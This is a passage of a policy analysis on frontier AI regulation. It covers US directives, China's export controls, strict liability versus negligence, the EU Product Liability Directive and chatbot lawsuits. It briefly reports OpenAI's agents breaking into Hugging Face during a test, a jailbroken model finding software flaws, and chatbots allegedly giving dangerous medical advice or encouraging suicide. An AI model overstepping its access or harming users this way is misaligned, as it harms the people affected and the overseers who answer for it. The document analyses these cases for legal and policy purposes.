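*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval of AI, and argues that the White House created something potentially worse. An agency set up by Congress would have to explain its decisions publicly and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

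OpenAI's experience supports this. At the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June and delayed the public launch, although the order made cooperation voluntary.

Londoño goes too far in concluding that the episode showed companies would face retaliation for refusing the voluntary tests. Anthropic had not refused them. It says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government. The government says it acted because Anthropic later declined to withdraw the model, which is a more ordinary reason for a regulator to act.

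The best defence of the directive is that officials believed they faced an urgent threat and had few other tools. Just Security similarly argues that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue private, one-off orders. A statutory blocking power, proposed in several bills before Congress, would give officials another option and developers a way to object.

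The testing framework the order called for did not make the process much clearer. The White House said in August that it had met its deadline but would not publish the document, and the threshold for covered models is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. An American developer therefore has to ask the government whether its model is covered, while a European developer can calculate whether its model will cross 10^25 operations.

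People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and only those that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, models would stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who used them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release.

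### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It would ban the export of some, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Others would need a licence.

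The draft covers companies that install restricted models on computers abroad. It does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. China therefore distinguishes between transferring a technology and letting people use it, roughly as American officials did before June.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, for instance through an open-source release, and eligible new open-source releases would get automatic licences. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register certain exports in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly. The Chinese government would keep some oversight of open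 releases, whereas the White House framework reportedly leaves them alone.

China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. But according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the same draft adds 12 technologies for making solar panels, which nobody thinks are inherently dangerous. Governments also use export controls to protect a commercial lead, so a control on AI models is weak evidence that officials regard them as weapons.

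### Where the comparison breaks down

A missile that leaves a warehouse is no longer in the warehouse, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. If each parameter takes two bytes, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters fill

(4 × 10^11) × 2 = 8 × 10^11 bytes, or 800 gigabytes.

An AI model with 800 gigabytes of weights would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 11 minutes. Customs officers would have little chance of stopping either kind of export.

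A closed model is easier to control than a missile, as long as its weights stay on the developer's computers. An arms company usually cannot disable a missile after delivery, whereas Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 customer within hours. Export controls therefore work better on closed models, which regulators can also supervise in other ways, than on open ones, which nobody can recall.

Most people use general-purpose models for peaceful reasons. Anthropic said the directive withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Dual-use law normally deals with this by restricting particular buyers and purposes, but a rule against all foreigners is hard to apply even inside one American workplace. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, through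 internal software or automated agents. For example, a hospital whose letter-drafting tool ran on Fable 5 would have had to ask its nurses about their citizenship.

Defenders also need the dangerous capability. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help a criminal exploit it or an engineer repair it. Executive Order 14409 tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The June directive cut defenders off along with everyone else. The later list of approved organisations suited defenders better, but a small utility is less likely than a large bank to know whom to ask to be added.

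If Kimi K2.7, a foreign model that anyone can download, could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, requiring a licence for Fable 5 alone could not keep that ability from a foreign spy agency. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." A control makes more sense when an American model can do something that no available rival can. If rivals would need six months to catch up, defenders would have up to six months to repair their software before then.

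### Encryption, spyware and chips

Supporters of controls can point out that governments have restricted similar dual-use technology before. The closest example is encryption, which, like AI, is software that people can copy and that banks and shops need as much as armies do. Even so, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996.

Companies could generally export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez tried enough of them to break a message from Netscape's export browser in eight days, using about 120 computers. Netscape had a much stronger version for Americans, but they had to prove they were entitled to it, and many settled for the weak one.

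Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. By 1999, a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The US government removed most of the controls in 2000.

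The export controls slowed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products for several years. This probably helped American intelligence agencies, though they have not published enough to measure the benefit. The harm to security lasted longer. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Hacking tools have been similarly hard to control. In 2013 about 40 countries that coordinate their export rules agreed to control software for breaking into computers. When the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the rule in 2015, security companies objected that they would need licences to discuss new software flaws with their own foreign staff. The department withdrew the proposal, and a narrower rule with exemptions for defensive work took effect only in 2022. How well licensing prevents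 misuse also depends on which government grants the licences. Israel licensed exports of the phone spyware Pegasus, and some of the governments that bought it used it against journalists and activists.

Controls on advanced chips have a better record. AsiaOne reports that they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Chinese rivals, although those rivals are finding ways around them. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that nobody can copy by downloading, and because very few companies can make the best ones. Only a few companies have the weights of a closed frontier model, which is a similar advantage, but a single theft or open release would end it.

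## Should developers pay for harm even when they were careful?

Approval rules and export controls can keep a dangerous model from the public, but they don't determine who bears the loss when a developer follows every rule and its model still helps somebody shut down a power grid. Negligence law would leave the loss with the victims, while strict liability would put it on the developer. Some legal scholars and campaigners want frontier AI developers to be strictly liable, as US courts already hold companies that do blasting with explosives, because the work is "abnormally dangerous".

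### The legal test

The American Law Institute has written two versions of the test. Most courts use the one in its Second Restatement of Torts, which lists six factors. An activity need not satisfy all six, but satisfying only one is not enough (Henson, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence as an Abnormally Dangerous Activity*). The factors give mixed results for a frontier model.

| Factor | Training and releasing a frontier model |
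|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people or property | Disputed, because nobody can measure the risk well |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Yes, for biological weapons or attacks on vital services |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Probably, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak |
| The activity is uncommon | Few companies train these models, but many people use them |
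| The place is unsuitable | Hardly relevant, as people can use a model from anywhere |
| The dangers outweigh the value to the community | Hard to show for a model that helps millions of people |

Judges usually start with a standard of reasonable care, and often apply nothing stricter. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. In a passage that Henson quotes, Posner wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities".

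Another case is closer to an AI developer's position. Monsanto sold PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, to Westinghouse, whose waste contaminated the sewers of Bloomington, Indiana. According to the Illinois Courts, the judges held that manufacturing PCBs is not abnormally dangerous and blamed the pollution on how Westinghouse had handled its waste. A developer could similarly blame harm from its model on whoever put it to use.

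The Third Restatement (2010), as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's course notes, reduces the test for strict liability to two conditions. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". This version leaves out the activity's value to the community, so a developer could not escape strict liability by showing that its model is useful.

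### Would a frontier model meet the test?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a leading advocate of strict liability for frontier AI, thinks the Third Restatement's test for abnormally dangerous activities could cover training a frontier model. Training one takes so much computing power that few companies can do it, so Weil considers the activity uncommon. He also believes that the risk remaining after reasonable care is "highly significant", but expects others to dispute this. He concedes that courts would not reach this result by applying existing law mechanically, and that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation".

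The small number of developers may not make the activity uncommon. The Third Restatement's commentary treats power lines as common, even where one company runs them all, because they reach most buildings. Frontier models similarly reach hundreds of millions of people. Ramakrishnan adds that more developers, including foreign ones, will soon have models with dangerous abilities, making those models harder to describe as uncommon. Shavell considers the requirement that an activity be uncommon a serious mistake, because it exempts every dangerous activity that is common.

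The test also suits accidents better than crimes. It measures the risk that remains when "all actors" take reasonable care, and a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus is not taking care. Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, but not to those who sell them. The Third Restatement's commentary on guns, which Ramakrishnan quotes, explains that the danger comes from their improper use rather than their sale.

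A developer that runs a model on its own computers produces every answer, so it does more than sell the model, while a developer that publishes the weights looks much more like a seller. Judges who followed the existing cases might therefore find it easier to impose strict liability for closed models than for open ones, although nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

### The case for strict liability

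Weil's main argument in *Your AI Breaks It?* is that negligence law examines too little of what a developer does. If somebody driving a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would check whether a developer had run the usual tests before releasing a model, but probably not whether the developer should have released such a poorly understood system at all.

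Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still leave a large risk. In that case, the responsible decision might be to wait. Regulators can't easily judge when waiting is necessary, because developers know far more about their own models. Strict liability would give developers a financial reason to use that knowledge. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". No court could name a precaution that would have prevented such a failure, so Weil expects the victims to lose negligence suits.

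The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has argued that it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI development are still so new. Weil (2025) responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's objection seems stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because only negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would do.

Henson applies the Second Restatement's six factors to a program that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program judged how sick patients were by predicting how much their care would cost. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients' care, so the program passed over many who were just as ill as the white patients it selected. After researchers discovered this, the manufacturer worked with them on a version that also predicted health, which cut the bias by 84%. Henson counts the remaining 16%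 as danger that reasonable care could not remove, and concludes that the program arguably satisfies three of the six factors. But one change removed most of the bias, so more care at the start would probably have prevented most of the harm, and negligence law already covers harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

Henson has a stronger argument about unforeseen failures. Researchers found that image-reading AI can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but they could not work out how. Suppose a cancer detector learned to do this and began misdiagnosing Black patients. Its designers would have had no reason to expect the problem, so the patients would probably lose a negligence case.

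Henson would therefore change the test for AI by dropping the factors about place and common usage and adding one for harms that designers cannot foresee even with reasonable care. Both changes have precedents. In 1946 Congress acknowledged that it could not predict the effects of civilian nuclear power, which the law later treated as abnormally dangerous. The Second Restatement made aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, even though flying was already common, because the people below have "no place to hide". Some courts, including Washington State's highest court, have since refused to follow the aircraft rule.

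The new factor conflicts with the Third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk. One way to reconcile them is to argue that a developer can foresee that its model will fail in surprising ways, even if it can't foresee the specific failures.

A third argument arose from a break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, according to *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, suggests making the company that hosts a model and its user jointly liable for the harm the model does. Jurors would then not have to decipher the latest research to decide what counted as reasonable care.

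However, the break-in is an awkward example for strict liability, which makes the most difference where danger remains despite careful precautions. Porcaro describes OpenAI as having tested the model with few safeguards, so Hugging Face would have a good argument that OpenAI was careless. The agents also took data without damaging anything physical, and Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for physical harm.

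### A model bill

Legislators can declare an activity abnormally dangerous without waiting for judges to extend the test. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, published a model bill for state legislatures that would do this, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable for any catastrophic harm that its model caused. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, which is also New York's threshold. The bill puts this figure in brackets so that each state can choose its own.

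Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure such as the power supply. The deaths and injuries may come from a single event or add up over any 12 months, across all of a developer's models.

Counting deaths over a year makes the bill broader than its title suggests. If a developer's models gave wrong doses that killed 100 unrelated patients in a year, all the families could claim under the bill. With 99 deaths, they would have to rely on other law and usually prove negligence or a defect. The first families to sue might not know which rule applied to them.

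More than one developer may have worked on a model, for instance when one company fine-tunes another's. Each developer above the threshold would be liable for the victims' whole loss, so a victim could collect full compensation from any of them that could pay. The companies could then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

A developer that published a model's weights would, for five years, be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of those weights or of models that other people derived from them. This would remove the doubt about whether an open-weight developer is merely a seller. But judges would still have to decide which harms were foreseeable, and that would bring back some of the uncertainty of negligence law.

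The bill would exempt hospitals, law firms, software companies, universities and ordinary users, as long as they weren't under common control with the developer. It would also exempt cloud providers, unless they had helped shape the model. The exemption covers only claims under the bill, so patients could still sue a hospital that used a model carelessly. Porcaro, by contrast, would make hosts and users pay as well as developers.

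The bill would also cancel any contract that made a customer cover the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute complains in its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that developers push responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. It adds that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

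### How carefully to release a model, and whether to release it

A developer decides how much care to take and whether to release its model at all, which economists call the level of care and the level of activity. As with the quarry blast, strict liability and negligence differ mainly in how they affect the level of activity.

Suppose releasing a model without special precautions has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and spending $10 million on tests and safeguards would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $20 million to $5 million, a reduction of $15 million for $10 million of spending.

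Both rules lead the developer to take these precautions. Without them, it can expect to pay $20 million in damages under either rule. If it takes them, it pays only their $10 million cost under negligence, because a careful developer owes no damages. Under strict liability it can also expect to pay $5 million in damages, for a total of $15 million. Both totals are below $20 million.

Now suppose that the release would earn the developer $3 million after it had paid for the precautions.

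| Expected result of a careful release | $ million |
|---|---|
| For the developer, under negligence | +3 |
| For the developer, under strict liability | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| For everybody, if outsiders gain nothing | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| For everybody, if outsiders gain $20 million | 3 + 20 − 5 = +18 |

The developer would release the model under negligence but not under strict liability. If outsiders gain nothing, strict liability gives the right result, since the release would do $2 million more harm than good. But suppose the model helps small utilities repair their software, and their customers gain $20 million for which the developer is paid nothing. Strict liability would then prevent a release with a net benefit of $18 million.

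Let *m* be what the developer earns after paying for care, *b* the benefit to outsiders, and *r* the expected harm that remains despite that care. The release is worthwhile if *m* + *b* is greater than *r*. Under strict liability, the developer ignores *b* and releases only if *m* is greater than *r*. Under negligence, it ignores both *b* and *r* and releases whenever *m* is positive. Strict liability tends to stop too many releases when outsiders gain a lot, while negligence tends to allow too many when the remaining risk is large. For frontier models, both *b* and *r* may be very large, and nobody has good estimates of either.

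The example assumes, as Weil does, that a court deciding a negligence case looks only at the defendant's precautions. Ramakrishnan disputes this. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A court could similarly find a developer negligent for releasing a model, however thoroughly the developer had tested it.

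If courts did this accurately, they would reach the right answer under a negligence rule in both versions of the example. The release would be unreasonable when outsiders gained nothing and reasonable when they gained $20 million. But if the remaining chance of harm were 0.2% instead of 0.5%, the expected harm would be $2 million, and the release would be reasonable even if outsiders gained nothing. A jury, like the verifiers under the House bills, would have no test to distinguish those two probabilities.

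Ramakrishnan has a more practical reason to expect negligence to work. Jurors would have little sympathy for a developer that called the harm unpredictable, because society has not accepted the risk of releasing AI systems that behave dangerously for reasons nobody understands. It does accept the ordinary risks of driving, which is why judges rarely question whether a car journey was necessary. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had defended itself by calling the harm unpredictable; developers had argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

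### Benefits the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. This affects whether they release a model, and they can also adjust how freely it answers questions about, say, the safe dose of a common medicine.

A good answer may prevent an overdose, but the developer earns almost nothing extra from it. If a few people used the same information to harm themselves, the developer would have to pay each time under strict liability. The developer would therefore be safer making the model refuse, even when most people asking had good reasons. Under negligence, the developer would have to pay only if providing the information was unjustified. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that fear of lawsuits and mistaken verdicts would cause some unnecessary refusals under negligence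 too, but judges can limit these by dismissing weak cases early.

Weil replies that if the benefits of a new model outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the expected damages through higher prices. Liability would slow development only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution. The argument works for benefits that customers pay for, but not for the utility customers in the example, who never buy anything from the developer.

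Weil and Shavell propose subsidies for those benefits. The government could keep strict liability and use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward developers for the good they do to outsiders. In the example, a subsidy of $20 million would turn the developer's expected loss of $2 million into a gain of $18 million, so the developer would release the model.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could calculate such a subsidy for a technology with so many uses. Even with a generous subsidy, refusing the medicine question would still be cheaper than answering it, because the developer would receive the money either way. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would change that, and no legislature is likely to create one soon.

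Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument about everyday answers. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only catastrophes, because a developer would have little reason to fear a single question about painkillers. But the Future of Life Institute's bill adds up deaths over 12 months, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users might worry that its models would contribute to 100 deaths in that time. It would then have the same incentive to make its models refuse.

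### Misuse by other people

A rule that made developers pay for every harmful use of a model would go too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Few people would want the developer to pay in either case. Developers of general-purpose models would also find such risks hard to insure, because they cannot foresee everything people might do with their models.

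Weil's version of strict liability is narrower. It covers foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous, so harm that followed from a programming lesson would probably not be covered. Congress has largely protected gun manufacturers from lawsuits over crimes committed with guns, but Weil argues that AI developers should have more responsibility for misuse. Developers can and do build safeguards against misuse into their models, whereas nobody knows how to make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder.

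Legislators could try to write that limit into law by applying strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new viruses. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would surely count as abnormally dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software might not, and one that finds flaws in simple software probably wouldn't. These abilities differ in how much risk they create and how good the reasons for releasing them are, and negligence law already considers both.

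Even a model with a very dangerous ability can be worth releasing. Ramakrishnan argues that once criminals can easily get hacking models, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers. Strict liability would not account for that benefit.

Several scholars would instead choose the liability rule according to the type of harm. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that negligence, product liability and strict liability should each govern some uses of AI. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) bases the choice on what kind of risk remains after due care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue would not make AI financial advisers pay for every loss, because much of the remaining risk comes from the market and affects everyone at once.

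By Logue's standard, the case for making the programming tutor's developer pay is weak, since the developer could do little to prevent the theft without making the tutor useless. The case is stronger for a developer whose model will explain how to make a virus more contagious, because that developer can stop the model from answering. It is much less clear whether anyone could insure that risk. Ramakrishnan also warns that strict liability may give a developer little reason to reduce harm any further once the damage would bankrupt it anyway.

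### Looking for risks and disclosing them

Fear of being sued discourages developers from looking for risks. Test results can help a developer show that it took care, but they may also help victims show that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew it could.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks this would only partly solve the problem, because evidence of bad behaviour would still increase what juries awarded. Evidence that a model can cause harm would also become more damaging, because that would be most of what victims still had to prove. And victims would have less reason to uncover and publicise what went on inside a company, such as the shortened safety testing that families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged.

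Strict liability can also encourage research into risks, because a developer that must pay for an accident even when it was careful has a good reason to find out how to prevent one, especially if the precautions are cheap. It is likely to have this effect when a harm would be easy to trace to the model, and to discourage research when the developer's own records would be the main evidence.

Publishing a model's weights makes harm much harder to trace. If a criminal attacks a water company with a model running on the developer's computers, the developer may have logs of what happened. If the criminal instead downloads the weights and runs the model privately, the water company may never learn which model it was.

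Developers can benefit from this uncertainty under either rule. But under negligence, a court may fault a developer for choosing the riskier kind of release without good reason. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability does not offset the benefit in this way, because it does not consider whether the choice was reasonable. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers responsible for open weights for five years, but the water company would still have to show whose model the criminal had used.

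## Who has to prove what when AI injures someone?

Even under strict liability, an injured person must show that a developer's model caused the harm, and the best evidence is often in the developer's files. Some laws and proposals therefore require courts to presume part of the victim's case unless the developer disproves it.

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner every day misses two doses and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot tells him to take all three tablets at once. He does, and that night he has a brain bleed that leaves him unable to work. In a similar real case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

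### What the man must prove

In an American negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. In a product liability case, they generally have to prove a defect instead of a duty and a breach.

The injured person's damage is obvious, and duty is usually simple to establish when a product physically injures its user. Duty is harder to establish when a user hurts somebody else. OpenAI faces a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

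Breach is harder to prove. The man needs to know how the developer tested medical questions, how often the model got doses wrong, and whether employees had raised concerns. Even if he gets this information, he needs an expert to explain it to a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the people qualified to explain it used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations depend on those developers for access to their models.

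Causation has two parts. The man must first show that the overdose caused the bleed, although blood thinners sometimes cause bleeding at the normal dose. If the risk of a serious bleed that night is *r* at the normal dose and *R* after three tablets, the chance that the overdose was responsible is (*R* − *r*)/*R*. If the overdose raised the risk from 2 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, that chance is 60%, and he meets the usual American standard of "more likely than not". If it raised the risk only to 3 in 100,000, the chance is 33% and he fails.

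He must also show that the developer's carelessness led to the bad answer. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so the same question might get a safe answer the next day. Even the developer may not know why its model recommended three tablets.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has made such claims easier to prove. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, explicitly counts software as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for injuries caused by a defect, even if it was careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release.

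The man would start by asking the court to order disclosure. He needs enough evidence to make his claim plausible. A copy of the conversation and his hospital records might be enough. The developer must then hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests on medical questions. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also make the developer present the evidence in an understandable form, which should prevent the developer from just handing over a huge volume of logs.

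The man still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 gives him five ways to have the court presume the defect or that link.

| What the court must find | What it then presumes | The blood-thinner claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Applies if the developer withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Difficult, since the AI Act's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 and mostly don't cover ordinary chatbots |
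| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The developer would deny that one wrong answer is an obvious malfunction |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Likely to apply, as overdoses of blood thinners typically cause bleeding |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Could apply if the model often gets missed doses wrong and nobody can explain why |

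The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce tests showing that the chatbot was as safe as users could reasonably expect, or a brain scan showing that the bleed began before the man took the tablets.

The developer escapes liability for a defective product if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because some model behaviour surprises everyone. It would probably fail here, since developers have known for years that chatbots invent facts. The developer also can't escape liability by blaming the defect on a post-release update that it controlled.

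The man could have more trouble if the developer argues that bad advice from a chatbot is information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The man would reply that his complaint is about the software that produced the advice. His argument seems better than the reader's, because the new directive covers software by name.

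Only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which excludes most harm from models still in testing.

### When the rules apply, and where

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December. If the man's chatbot came out in November, the 1985 directive would apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that covers software. A substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers update their chatbots often, so courts will probably have to decide which updates are substantial.

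Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. More have probably finished since, because Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to pass their laws in the autumn. In a country that misses the deadline, the man generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. But judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and he might be able to sue the government for his losses.

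The presumptions may also work differently from country to country, although the directive is supposed to set one level of protection. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted an easier test than "excessive difficulties". The ordinary standard of proof varies too. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts a likely defect would greatly help claimants there. The rule may change less in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

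### The directive the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. Courts could also have presumed that a proven breach had caused the AI system's output, if the claimant showed that this link was reasonably likely and that the output had caused the damage.

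The dropped proposal would have helped some people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Suppose biased software ranks a job applicant last. The applicant has no claim under product liability law because losing a job is not an injury. Under the proposal, an applicant who proved that the software company had failed to check its data for bias could have asked the court to presume that this failure caused the low ranking.

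*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The Commission also said it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the European Parliament.

Interest in AI liability law has revived since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the European Parliament see the recent incidents as evidence of gaps in the law. One of them, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, wants a liability act that covers testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied in an October debate that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act does not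 provide compensation, however, so this is a fair objection to more safety rules but doesn't help an injured person.

### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American states have not settled whether software is a product or a service. Someone injured by a chatbot must prove negligence if it counts as a service, but can sue over a defect if it counts as a product. In some states, they may then need to show only that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

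The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and she alleged that the app's design was dangerous and led to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her case. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The man with the blood thinner could therefore face much the same argument in Florida as in Europe over whether the software or its words had harmed him.

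At that stage of a case, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, which means no jury will decide it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still in progress. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to release the model before a Google launch. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they claim both negligence and strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly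 urged him to seek help.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with similar ones in an order that concerned only how to manage them (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that there were twelve cases at first, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 by 1 December. No jury has yet weighed the families' evidence.

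Congress could settle for the whole country whether AI systems are products, but it has not passed the bill that would do so. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Under the bill, the man would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but he would still have to prove what was wrong with it.

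### Accidents that speak for themselves

Negligence law already has a way to help people who cannot find out what went wrong. In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but the judges reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Under it, a jury can usually infer carelessness from the accident but does not have to.

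Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop a similar rule for AI. A victim who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. Unlike product liability, the rule would cover models that a developer used internally or lost to thieves.

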